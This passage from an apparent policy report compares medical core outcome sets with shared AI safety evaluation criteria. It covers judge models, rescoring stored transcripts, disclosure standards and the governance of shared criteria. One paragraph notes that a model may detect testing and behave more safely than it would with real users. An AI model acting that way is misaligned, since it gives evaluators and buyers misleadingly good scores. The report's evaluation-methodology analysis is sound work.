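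The timing fits the idea that regulators caused the increase. A company seeking approval for a drug has a reason to measure what the regulator recommends. Hughes and colleagues note that over 80% of the trials in the second study had commercial funding, and that the third study found industry-funded trials more likely to measure the full set.

However, we can't use the timing to separate the regulators' influence from that of the set itself. Trials take years to design, fund and publish, so a set from 1994 might have begun to affect published trials in the late 1990s even if the FDA had ignored it. The regulators' guidance also drew on the organizations that had helped create the set. Biologics, a new class of drugs, also arrived after 1994, and 33 of the 39 trials of these drugs measured the full set. Without the biologics trials, the figure for later drug trials would be 53% instead of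 65%.

The researchers' own accounts suggest that the set affected what they measured. Of 24 who had known about it and measured all of it in a drug trial, 21 said it directly influenced their choice. But only half of the drug researchers whom Kirkham and colleagues contacted replied, and some were recalling decisions from many years earlier.

Osteoarthritis is a partial counterexample. Uptake of its set fell over time, and regulators' recommendations for the disease were inconsistent. Regulators' endorsement probably helped by giving companies a reason to use a set that specialists already accepted, but I don't think regulators alone deserve the credit. Most sets don't have that endorsement. *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* found relevant American or European guidance for only 38 of 98 sets.

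### What a funder's recommendation achieved

Funders have less power than drug regulators, but they can influence a trial while it is still a proposal. In January 2012, the Health Technology Assessment programme, a British public funder, began telling applicants to include an established core set unless they had a good reason not to, and directed them to COMET's database. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* (Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues, 2019) examined the next four years of researcher-led applications for new studies, 95 in all, and surveyed the applicants.

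At least 36 applicants had looked for a core set somewhere. A published set existed for 24 of the applications, and seven of those included it. All 47 applicants who completed the survey said they had consulted the funder's guidance, but only ten said they had followed its advice to search the database. Four applicants wrote that they had searched the database and found nothing, although it contained a relevant set for two of them.

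Hughes and colleagues plausibly conclude that a funder can have an impact, but their study included no applications from before the recommendation for comparison. Some applicants might have used a core set anyway, especially the six who had helped to develop one.

### Could reviewers combine more trials?

Inconsistent outcomes cause problems for reviewers. In *Outcome choice and definition in systematic reviews leads to few eligible studies*, Saldanha, Lindsley and colleagues (2020) looked at reviews of eye treatments from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Of 125 reviews with at least two studies, 51 had no meta-analysis of the main outcome. In 21 of these, fewer than two studies had measured that outcome. In 16, the studies had measured it in different ways, and in nine, at different times. One review of drugs for inflammation after cataract surgery covered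 48 trials, none of which reported the reviewers' main outcome, the share of patients with inflammation after one week.

A list of what to measure might have helped with the 21 reviews in which studies hadn't measured the outcome, but it wouldn't have helped with the 16 in which studies had used different methods.

Yordanov, Dechartres and colleagues (2018), in *Avoidable waste of research related to outcome planning and reporting*, found a similar problem across medicine. Of 2,711 trials in Cochrane reviews, 78% were missing from at least one meta-analysis of an important outcome. The team then examined recent trials in more detail and estimated that 63% had at least one avoidable gap, meaning an outcome that the researchers had planned or measured but not reported properly, or one that would have been easy and cheap to measure.

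These studies show how much core sets could help, but they don't measure the effect core sets have had. *Can a core outcome set improve the quality of systematic reviews?* (Kirkham, Gargon and colleagues, 2013) found that Cochrane review groups with a central policy on outcomes had no less missing data than groups without one. But this is a poor test of core sets, because a policy for reviewers can't change what earlier trials measured.

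The evidence of benefit is thin, because none of these studies compares how many trials reviewers could combine before and after a core set appeared. High uptake in rheumatoid arthritis doesn't show that those trials can be combined, since Kirkham's team accepted many different instruments for the same outcome. Williamson, Barrington and colleagues (2022), in *Review finds core outcome set uptake in new studies and systematic reviews*, say that uptake is low in most areas and that researchers still need to test which ways of promoting the sets work.

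### Why researchers don't use the sets

Many researchers don't know that a relevant set exists. Of 13 who had run drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis without measuring the full set, nine had been unaware of it when they designed the trial. Clarke and Williamson (2015), in *Core outcome sets and trial registries*, suggest that registries ask about core sets when researchers register a trial. This would remind researchers to look for one and let reviewers notice if a core outcome was later dropped from the published results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a widely used guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to explain their choice of outcomes and say whether those outcomes belong to a core set.

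Knowing about core outcome sets won't persuade every researcher to use them. In Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues' survey, 68% of the 31 researchers who replied named their own preferences about outcomes as a barrier to using them. For nine of the trials in that study, the researchers would also have had to choose between several relevant sets, and COMET's database doesn't indicate which one to use.

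Others worry about the extra work. Green, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the perspectives of selectors and collecters of trial outcome data*, interviewed 29 people involved in trials. One investigator recalled dreading requests to add "just" one more measurement, because the people who asked didn't see the work involved. A defender of core sets could reply that researchers would have room for a core set, at least a short one, if they dropped some of the data they collect but never use. Green and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which a median of 82% of collected data never appeared in the associated publications.

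A more serious problem is that many sets don't specify how to measure their outcomes. Researchers published a core set for eczema in 2011, but they didn't agree on instruments for quality of life, long-term control and itch intensity until April 2019. Even then, according to *Recommended core outcome instruments for health‐related quality of life*, they allowed two instruments for long-term control and couldn't agree on how often to use them.

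Developers of core outcome sets can also neglect the people who will have to use them. Karumbi and colleagues report that no project to develop a set had begun in Africa or South America by the end of 2019. The share of sets with participants from low- and middle-income countries did rise, from 15% before 2014 to 28% between 2014 and 2019. One response is to revise an existing set locally instead of starting again. *To adopt or adapt an existing neonatal core outcome set in Kenya* describes a plan to do this for research on newborn babies. But if many countries revised the same set independently, trials that used it would become less comparable.

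Even a successful set goes out of date. OMERACT later added fatigue to its set, but only four of the 19 trials from 2007 or later in Kirkham's sample reported it. Checking uptake can help developers decide when to revise a set. If most trials omit one of its outcomes and measure something else, the developers should find out whether researchers are unaware of the set or have a good reason to disagree with it.

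### Three core sets in a few months

Researchers quickly agreed on core outcomes for COVID-19. By July 2020, they had registered more than 4,000 trials and developed three core outcome sets. *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* reports that all three included death and respiratory failure in hospitalized patients. The sets therefore agreed well on the most severe outcomes, but the paper also reports that trials rarely included patient-reported outcomes, such as coughing.

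Core outcome sets developed quickly weren't always short. *Core Outcome Set for Clinical Trials of COVID-19* was based on a review of 97 trial protocols, a two-round Delphi study, a patient questionnaire and a video meeting. The resulting set included death, but also viral load, body temperature and several measures of oxygen in the blood. Many of the 4,000 trials had probably chosen their outcomes before any of the sets appeared.

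Agreement on severe outcomes was still useful. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19* combined mortality data from 33 trials of blood plasma from recovered patients, 20 of them unpublished, and noted that developers of core sets had also chosen death from any cause as an important outcome. Most trials of a deadly disease would record deaths anyway, so this isn't strong evidence that the sets made the analysis possible. Agreement on a less obvious outcome, such as lasting fatigue, would be a better test.

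### How far the analogy with AI goes

A trial compares two groups of patients on the same instrument, so a constant offset in a pain questionnaire cancels out. Most comparisons of AI systems lack this advantage. A hospital choosing between two chatbots usually compares vendors' scores from different rubrics, so the rubrics need equal intercepts as well as equal loadings.

Shared safety criteria must therefore do more than a core outcome set does. If companies agreed only on which harms to test for, they would have copied the least useful part of the medical model.

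AI also changes faster than most diseases. The arthritis set took about 15 years to reach 60 to 70% of trials, while HELM Safety went from launch to maintenance mode in 19 months. But much of the delay in medicine comes from the trials, whereas an evaluator can add a criterion to a rubric and have results the same day. Criteria should also last longer than test questions. For example, no chatbot should casually recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, however new the model is. Agents that can delete files or spend money need new criteria, though, so a shared set would still require more frequent revision than a medical one.

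A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would with real users. Patients know they are in a trial too, which can affect how much pain they report but not the joint damage visible on an X-ray. With AI, testing may change the behavior that evaluators want to measure. If several organizations used the same criteria on such a model, they could all get the same misleadingly good score, and their agreement might make buyers trust it more.

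Like AI developers, drug companies test their own products, and industry-funded trials were the most likely to use the arthritis core outcome set. But drug companies had to satisfy a regulator, and outsiders could check trial registries to see what the companies had planned to measure. An AI developer that tests its own model in private may face neither check. Registering the criteria and the judge configuration beforehand would make the second check possible, so the practice of registration carries over well from medicine.

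Safety evaluators often have less settled definitions. Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, but harm from copyright violations is much more open to dispute. Many medical outcomes are also hard to agree on, as the eight years of work on eczema show. The COVID-19 sets suggest that evaluators could start with the most severe and least disputed harms and take longer to define the rest.

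The biggest advantage of AI evaluation over clinical trials is that evaluators can rescore stored transcripts, whereas nobody can go back and ask a patient from a 1995 trial how tired they felt. If evaluators discover next year that they forgot an important harm, they can grade old transcripts for it, but only if someone kept the transcripts and the conversations gave the model a chance to cause that harm. For example, a transcript in which nobody mentions their medicines can't show whether a chatbot checks for drug interactions. Still, being able to rescore transcripts makes flaws in the first version of a rubric matter much less than they would in medicine.

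It also makes the benefit of shared criteria easier to test. Several organizations could grade the same transcripts with their own rubrics and then with the shared criteria. If the scores didn't move closer together, the organizations would know within weeks that the criteria weren't working, and could change the definitions or the judges before asking anyone else to adopt the criteria.

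## What could shared core criteria with local additions look like?

A core outcome set leaves medical researchers free to measure other outcomes too. Safety evaluators could copy this by agreeing on a few core criteria, fixing the judge configuration for those criteria, and letting every organization add local ones. Evaluators can also grade a stored transcript as often as they want, which gives them options that medical researchers lack.

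The table compares four designs. No source proposes them as a set of alternatives, so the comparison is this report's synthesis. Several existing projects already use parts of these designs.

| Design | What organizations share | What they can compare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core criteria plus local criteria | A few criteria and the exact judge configuration for them | Verdicts on the core criteria | Agreeing on definitions and keeping one judge in use |
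| Local rubrics linked by anchors | A set of transcripts that everyone grades | Average scores, roughly, if the rubrics cover the same harms | Making, protecting and regrading the anchors |
| Rescoring under a common rubric | Stored transcripts, or access to them | Verdicts on anything the transcripts can test | Protecting private and hazardous material |
| Full disclosure without common scoring | The rubric, the judge configuration and ideally every verdict | Only what readers can recalculate | Documenting everything |

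### The same rubric with different test prompts

All four designs deal only with how organizations grade transcripts, but a score also depends on what the evaluators asked the system.

Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions about medicines and appointments, and a bank's assistant answers questions about accounts and makes payments. Both can look up confidential records. A privacy regulator wants to know which assistant is more likely to reveal records to the wrong person, so the hospital and the bank agree on one definition of a breach and use the same judge configuration.

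Some test requests are easy to refuse, such as a stranger asking about a neighbor. Others are harder, such as a man who knows a woman's date of birth, says he is her husband and claims there is an emergency. These are invented results:

| | Hospital assistant | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches on easy requests | 2% | 4% |
| Breaches on hard requests | 20% | 30% |
| Share of hard requests in the organization's own test | 80% | 10% |
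| Breaches in the organization's own test | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Breaches in a shared test, half of it hard requests | 11% | 17% |

The bank's assistant is worse with both kinds of request, but its breach rate in its own test is less than half the hospital's, because the bank tested it mostly on easy requests. Neither a better rubric nor an error-free judge would help.

The simplest remedy is to give both assistants the same requests. If that's impossible, the organizations can publish separate results for easy and hard requests, and the regulator can calculate what each assistant would have scored on a common mix. Statisticians adjust death rates for age in the same way when they compare a country with a young population to one with an older population. The method works only if the hospital and the bank define "easy" and "hard" the same way.

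Writing shared requests for such different assistants takes some care. A bank has no blood test results, so evaluators might write matched pairs, with a husband asking for test results in one version and an account balance in the other. The two versions may differ in difficulty, since an assistant might be more willing to help a worried husband with a medical question. The comparison is safer with requests that could reach either assistant unchanged. For example, someone who wants to die might say so to a bank's assistant while asking about their debts.

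### Core criteria plus local criteria

Suppose the hospital and the bank adopt three core criteria. The assistant must keep other people's records confidential, direct a user who may be suicidal to human help, and ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, such as canceling a surgery or sending a payment. The hospital adds a criterion on dangerous drug combinations, and the bank adds one on warning customers about likely scams.

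Besides agreeing on the wording of the three criteria, the organizations would need to use the same judge model and version, full prompt, settings and rule for turning verdicts into a score. Zhang's prompts all shared one definition of harm, but one model's harmful rate still moved by 24 points. The organizations should also grade the core criteria and their local additions in separate calls to the judge. If the hospital put its drug criterion into the same prompt, the judge might grade confidentiality more strictly or leniently, which would affect only the hospital's scores.

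The regulator would then have these results, again invented:

| Result | Hospital | Bank | Can the regulator compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches on 500 shared requests | 11% | 17% | Yes |
| Breaches on the organization's own requests | 16.4% | 6.6% | No, because the requests differ |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 1.5% | Not tested | No |
| Fails to warn about a likely scam | Not tested | 4% | No |
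| Total score for core and local criteria | 91 | 88 | No, because the criteria and weights differ |

The 6-point gap on the shared requests has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the bank's assistant is probably worse at protecting records. This conclusion assumes the judge makes similar errors with both assistants. The organizations should check that by having human raters grade a sample from each. The rates also don't measure how often such requests arrive in practice or how much damage a breach does.

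Organizations that share core criteria should report the result for each one separately. People will be tempted to compare the totals, but these are the least meaningful numbers in the table, since the hospital could raise its total just by giving more points to whatever its assistant does well.

The extra judge calls are cheap, but organizations need much more time to negotiate the definitions and keep the judge configuration the same for years. Companies retire their models, so an open-weight judge that organizations can download would be safer than one its developer can switch off. When organizations have to replace the judge, they can grade the same batch of transcripts with the old and new judges to see how far the scores move.

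How well this design fits local needs depends on the local criteria. The three core criteria are general enough to suit both organizations, but they measure almost nothing about whether the hospital's assistant gives safe medical advice. Someone choosing between two hospitals' assistants would also want to compare how they handle dangerous drug combinations. Hospitals could therefore agree on a second layer of medical criteria, and banks on a layer about money, with each organization adding its own criteria on top. Each extra layer would take more negotiation but allow comparisons that matter more to the people making them.

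*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest existing example of a shared core. It covers 12 categories of hazard: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and finance. An ensemble of judge models decides whether each response violates a common standard, and the tested system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

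Most of the grades depend on how a system's rate of violations compares with a reference system's. This makes them easy to understand, but if MLCommons switched to a safer reference, an unchanged chatbot could get a lower grade. Anyone comparing grades from different years would need to know which reference each one used.

The list of hazards also suits a general chatbot better than a specialist one. Giving specialized advice is the hospital assistant's job, so the hospital would need local criteria to separate good advice from bad. *AILuminate* treats bias as an additional hazard, outside the 12, and Artificial Analysis left it out of its index too, so people who design common scores seem to agree that bias is a hard hazard to start with. Intellectual property may also be hard, since copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to wording in Zhang's experiment.

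### Local rubrics linked by anchor transcripts

Some organizations will refuse to adopt anyone else's criteria. They can keep their own rubrics but all grade the same set of anchor transcripts, then use those scores to estimate a conversion between their scales.

This design lets each organization keep the rubric that fits its needs, but scores can be converted only where the rubrics cover the same harms. The hospital's rubric doesn't cover scams and the bank's doesn't cover drug combinations, so converting one total score to the other would produce a number with no clear meaning. At most, the two organizations could link their scores for confidentiality, which both rubrics cover.

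Even there, they might disagree about what confidentiality means. Suppose that in one anchor transcript the assistant tells a caller, "Yes, she has an appointment on Tuesday, but I can't say what it's for." Under the hospital's rubric, this is a breach because it reveals that the woman is a patient. The bank's rubric covers only the contents of records, so the assistant passes. No formula can correct for this difference, but the organizations now know exactly what to discuss.

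Three types of harm would need 120 to 240 anchors, at 40 to 80 for each type. A company that already grades thousands of transcripts could grade that many, but someone would also have to write them. The conversion also doesn't correct for the difference in test requests, so the bank's 6.6% would still look better than the hospital's 16.4%.

Anchors would be more useful to two hospitals with similar rubrics than to a hospital and a bank. The hospital and the bank would mainly use them as an easy way to find out where their rubrics differ, which they could do before trying to write core criteria.

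### Rescoring stored transcripts

If organizations keep their transcripts, each can use its own rubric without agreeing on anything before testing. Someone can later grade all the transcripts with a common rubric.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. Three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) worked together on a travel plan. The booking agent's instructions deliberately named the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything the other two wrote. A judge model then checked the outputs against six facts and flagged every fact an output contradicted.

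When the agents saw each other's work, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this to mean that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. But a planner might write that the booking record has Lisbon where the task has Barcelona. The judge would flag that sentence because it contains the wrong city, even though the planner noticed the error and didn't adopt it.

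Rodrigues had saved the outputs, so three judge models from different companies could grade them again with a more precise question. For each fact, they decided whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed one to somebody else, gave the right value or didn't mention the fact. If $H_A$ is the rate of asserted errors and $H_T$ is the rate of attributed ones, a judge that flags every mention measures their sum:

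$$H_M = H_A + H_T$$

These are the rates for one of the models that Rodrigues used as agents:

| What the judges counted | No messages | Agents saw everything | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction (original judge) | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| Any mention of a wrong value (new judges) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong values attributed to somebody else | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong values asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

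The new judges roughly reproduced the original increase when they counted mentions. When they counted only asserted errors, they found a small decrease instead, which could be due to chance. The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the graded outputs after seeing the others' work. Most of the judges found that the agent attributed the wrong destination to somebody else in 49 of these outputs and gave the right destination in the other one.

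The same mistake would be easy to make with a safety rubric. To warn a customer about a scam, the bank's assistant may have to repeat what the scammer told the customer to do. A good warning could therefore fail a criterion that prohibits instructions to move money to a stranger's account, while a response that ignored the scam would pass.

The rescoring doesn't settle whether errors spread. Nobody has yet checked the new labels against human ones. When Rodrigues tried two Claude models as judges with six versions of the prompt, one of the 12 combinations showed a small increase in asserted errors. In a new set of trials, asserted errors fell by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an error, but rose by 0.016 if one judge was enough. There is good evidence that most of the original increase came from counting reports of errors as errors, but much weaker evidence on whether the agents' own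 errors rose or fell slightly.

As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explained its reasoning first and reached the reply length limit before it had finished giving verdicts. Under the analysis plan, a missing verdict counted as "no error". With two of the prompts, so many verdicts were missing that even mentions of wrong values seemed to fall. A common rubric therefore needs a limit on the length of the judge's reply and a rule for missing verdicts.

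Rescoring is cheap. The main analysis covered 1,832 outputs with 5,757 calls to the judges, which cost $2.71 in total. Human labels for just 120 of the outputs are still pending.

But organizations can rescore only what they kept. An earlier version of the study also reported that errors spread between agents, a claim Rodrigues has withdrawn. Those runs saved the judge's summaries but not the outputs, so nobody can check how many of the flagged errors were real. An organization that stores only scores and short explanations will have the same problem when someone questions its rubric.

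Better grading also can't make up for a flawed test. In one of Rodrigues' later experiments, 304 of 720 replies hit the length limit when the agents saw each other's work, compared with 1 of 720 when they didn't. Rodrigues didn't treat the lower rate of asserted errors as a finding, because some replies may have stopped before the agent could make a mistake. Stored transcripts can also lack information needed to apply a new criterion. If the hospital's transcripts don't record whether the caller had passed an identity check, a judge can't tell whether the assistant was right to reveal anything.

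### Transcripts that organizations can't share

The hospital can't simply send its patients' conversations to a regulator, let alone a bank. Deleting names may not be enough, because a rare disease and the name of a small town can together identify someone. But if the hospital blacks out everything confidential, the judge can no longer see whether the assistant revealed it.

Tests with invented patients avoid most of this problem. Vatanparvar and colleagues used synthetic medical records for their 1,200 scenarios, and transcripts from such a test contain no real person's medical history. The hospital would still learn things from real conversations that it can't learn from simulated ones, so it would probably want to grade both.

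Organizations can also apply the rubric to their transcripts without releasing them. The hospital could run the common judge on its own computers and publish only the verdicts. This requires an open-weight judge, because using a model hosted by another company would mean sending that company the conversations. The hospital could cheat by leaving out its worst transcripts, so an outside evaluator with permission to see the records should choose a random sample and regrade it.

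Hazardous content is harder to deal with, because even a synthetic transcript may contain instructions for making a weapon. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group in which invited experts compare published methods for biological evaluations. They discuss the methods at a high level, without operational details. That may be enough to find differences between methods, but it isn't enough to rescore a transcript.

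*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial solution. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party. The same institute could grade several developers' transcripts with one rubric and publish only the results. Readers would then have to trust the institute instead of each developer separately.

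Government institutes haven't agreed on this either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold among the open questions.

A common rubric would be most valuable for dangerous transcripts, since few people can check them. If developers can't share these transcripts, it makes sense for them to agree on core criteria for the harms involved before testing, so that each can at least publish comparable verdicts.

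### Full disclosure without common scoring

Organizations could publish their rubrics and judge configurations instead of adopting common scoring. Publishing these wouldn't by itself make any scores comparable, but readers could see which scores aren't comparable and why. If readers also had the individual verdicts, they could recompute the scores using the same weights. Another organization could also apply a published rubric to its own transcripts.

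Organizations can disclose their rubrics without changing them, so each rubric can still fit local needs. Disclosure costs little money, but it makes it easier for developers to train their models towards a rubric.

McCaslin and colleagues show what thorough disclosure would involve in STREAM, a set of 28 reporting criteria they refined with feedback from 23 experts. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies. If a language model did the grading, the report should describe that model and any changes to it, explain the grading process, and state whether anyone compared the grades with those of human raters or other judges. STREAM was written for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the hospital could use the same items to describe its own judge.

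Such details matter even when two tests share a name. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and readers can know this only if the developer documents the change.

A high STREAM score shows only that the reporting is good. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

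Other projects try to collect results from many organizations in one format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a format and a public database of evaluation results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. Contributors can also add the model's output for each prompt, which others would need in order to rescore it.

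The database holds about 230,000 results, which the team converted from 31 formats. They found basic inconsistencies along the way. For example, evaluators reported perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, per token, per word or per byte. Scores on nominally the same evaluation can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. If two results conflict, the database keeps both, which is sensible because people may not yet know which is right. Reusing the results could also save a lot of money, since IBM Research estimates that reproducing them could cost up to $370,000.

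Contributors may leave fields blank, and often do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines this database with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The resulting tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It traces each score to a specific metric and part of a benchmark, and flags missing information and conflicting results.

| What Reuel and colleagues checked | Result |
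|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median share of the recommended documentation available for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results on the same metric from several organizations that differ by more than 5% | 94 of 181 |

Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

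The figure of 94 in 181 needs some caution because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark, so a small test could exceed it by chance. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party. But even that figure covers only the few cases anyone could check, since almost every result comes from a single party.

For most benchmarks, the "basic settings" are only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Both apply to the tested model, not the judge, so a result could pass this check even if readers knew nothing about the rubric. The tool can also record the judge configuration, but custom safety rubrics are often private and may never reach a public database. Reporting on these rubrics is probably worse than these figures suggest.

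Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports cover the auditor's identity and access to resources, the evaluation's scope and methods, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. Most existing reports leave out details such as conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, notes that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests and therefore disclose information differently. It proposes principles for all of them.

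So a disclosure-only system would work much better in theory than it does now. The hospital and the bank could publish everything about their rubrics, which would let the regulator see that they define a breach differently. But if their reports were like most in the database, the regulator would see only two percentages.

### What evaluators have agreed on

Evaluators have made more progress agreeing on how to run and report tests. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the Evals-Consensus project has published guidance based on a public consultation and a Delphi study. Individuals and organizations from around the world signed an accompanying statement of support.

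The project overlaps with the work on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces David Manheim, who also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, as the project's head of methodology. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracted 730 recommendations. Their review fed into a Delphi study then under way, presumably the same one.

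The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, which people with very different ideas of harm can agree on. They would have to agree separately on which harms every organization should test for and how to define them. The hospital and the bank could follow all of the guidance and still disagree about whether "she has an appointment on Tuesday" is a breach of confidentiality.

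## Who would set, maintain and enforce shared criteria?

The hospital and the bank could agree by phone on whether "she has an appointment on Tuesday" is a breach. Several hundred organizations would need someone to make that decision for them, and to keep making similar ones as chatbots change.

### Eight tasks

Running a set of shared criteria involves at least eight tasks, and scores can stop being comparable if any of them goes undone.

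| Task | What goes wrong if nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Decide who votes | The criteria reflect the views of whoever had time to attend |
| Define the constructs | The hospital and the bank both report "breaches" but count different things |
| Approve changes and number versions | A vendor compares its score under a new, easier version with a rival's score under the old one |
| Replace a judge model that its developer withdraws | Every chatbot seems to become safer or more dangerous overnight |
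| Hold hidden test items | Developers train their models on the questions |
| Check that organizations apply the rubric alike | One organization changes a setting and its scores drift away from the others' |
| Admit local criteria to the core | The core goes out of date, or grows too long to use |
| Hear disputes | An organization that finds a mistake by the judge corrects it only in its own results |

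The voting rule matters as much as the list of voters. Suppose a committee copies the medical rule that 70% must support a criterion, and three large developers each hold 12 of the 100 votes. If they oppose a criterion on self-harm and everyone else supports it, it gets 64% and fails. Any group with more than 30% of the votes has a veto. Counting developers, deployers and users separately makes it even easier to block a criterion if all three groups must agree. The pain researchers' compromise also accepted an outcome that 90% of one group considered critical. Under that rule, users could add a criterion over the developers' objections.

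The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, recommends software-style version numbers in its *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026. In version 2.1.3, the first number changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. That scheme is risky for a judge's prompt, because a slight rewording looks like a bug fix, and rewording alone moved one model's harmful rate by 20 points in Zhang's experiment. Numbering changes by their effect would be safer. The maintainers could grade a fixed batch of transcripts with both versions and change the first number whenever the scores move by more than an agreed amount.

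Replacing the judge is easier if organizations have kept their transcripts. These are invented breach rates for the hospital's assistant:

| | 2026 transcripts | 2027 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 12% | Withdrawn |
| New judge | 8% | 9% |

The assistant probably got slightly worse, since the new judge finds more breaches in 2027 than in 2026, yet the published rate would fall from 12% to 9%. To make the two years comparable, the hospital only has to regrade its 2026 transcripts with the new judge, which it can do even after the old judge is gone.

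Using hidden test items can expose them, because an evaluator usually reaches a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can read every question. Whoever holds the items therefore has to retire them after some number of uses, or get the developer to promise not to store them and have someone check that it doesn't.

It is simpler to check that organizations apply the rubric the same way. The maintainers can send them all the same 200 transcripts. Organizations that use the same judge configuration should get nearly identical verdicts, which nobody could expect from separate teams of human raters. If nine organizations find about 30 breaches and the tenth finds 18, the tenth has probably changed something.

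The last two tasks need published rules. The bank's criterion on scams might belong in the core, since scammers also send fake hospital bills, but somebody has to decide how much evidence to require before adding it. Rheumatologists took four years to add fatigue after patients had confirmed its importance. If a disputed criterion turns out to be faulty, the maintainers should correct it for everyone. For example, if the judge fails the bank for repeating a scammer's instructions in a warning, it has probably failed other organizations for the same thing, and all of them need new scores.

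### Public institutes and formal standards

The institutes' network is best suited to the technical tasks. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under its guidance on comparisons, evaluators may adapt prompts to each model in some tests, as in OpenAI's playbook, but should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. They should also check the judge against human raters on a representative sample, keep full logs of both the judge's and the model's work, and consider keeping questions private.

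However, the guidance mostly covers tests of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, agents and propensity (how a model tends to behave). It also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. Most uses of a shared safety rubric therefore fall outside the guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, so it may fill part of this gap.

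The network's members have shown they can do the checking by tracing the gap between their math results to its causes and nearly closing it. Government institutes can also hold dangerous test items that a hospital shouldn't have. But the network's advice to outside evaluators is not binding, and only governments belong to the network, so hospitals and patients would need another way to vote on the criteria.

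In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the draft guidance that the network's guidance is largely based on. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI as the federal government's main institution for the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* replies that OpenAI specified the legal structure, especially the part that would override state laws, in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment institutions that the rest of the plan depends on.

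A rival American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), argues that AI has "no common measuring stick". It calls for NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, harms that few people dispute. An agency can assign a laboratory a biosafety level by asking which germs it handles, but to assign an AI model a hazard level, it would need measurements that companies now make in different ways.

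Formal standards bodies have well-tested procedures for voting, revisions and appeals, but an international standard usually takes about three years, longer than HELM Safety was active. A standard could still define terms that rarely change, such as what counts as a breach of confidentiality, and leave the judge's prompt to a faster body. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a similar role for the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria that third parties can check. Its plans come closer than most to writing a shared rubric, although OpenAI would have helped found the body that writes the criteria for its own models.

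### The companies' plan for a standards authority

In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading American developers each favored a different institution, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

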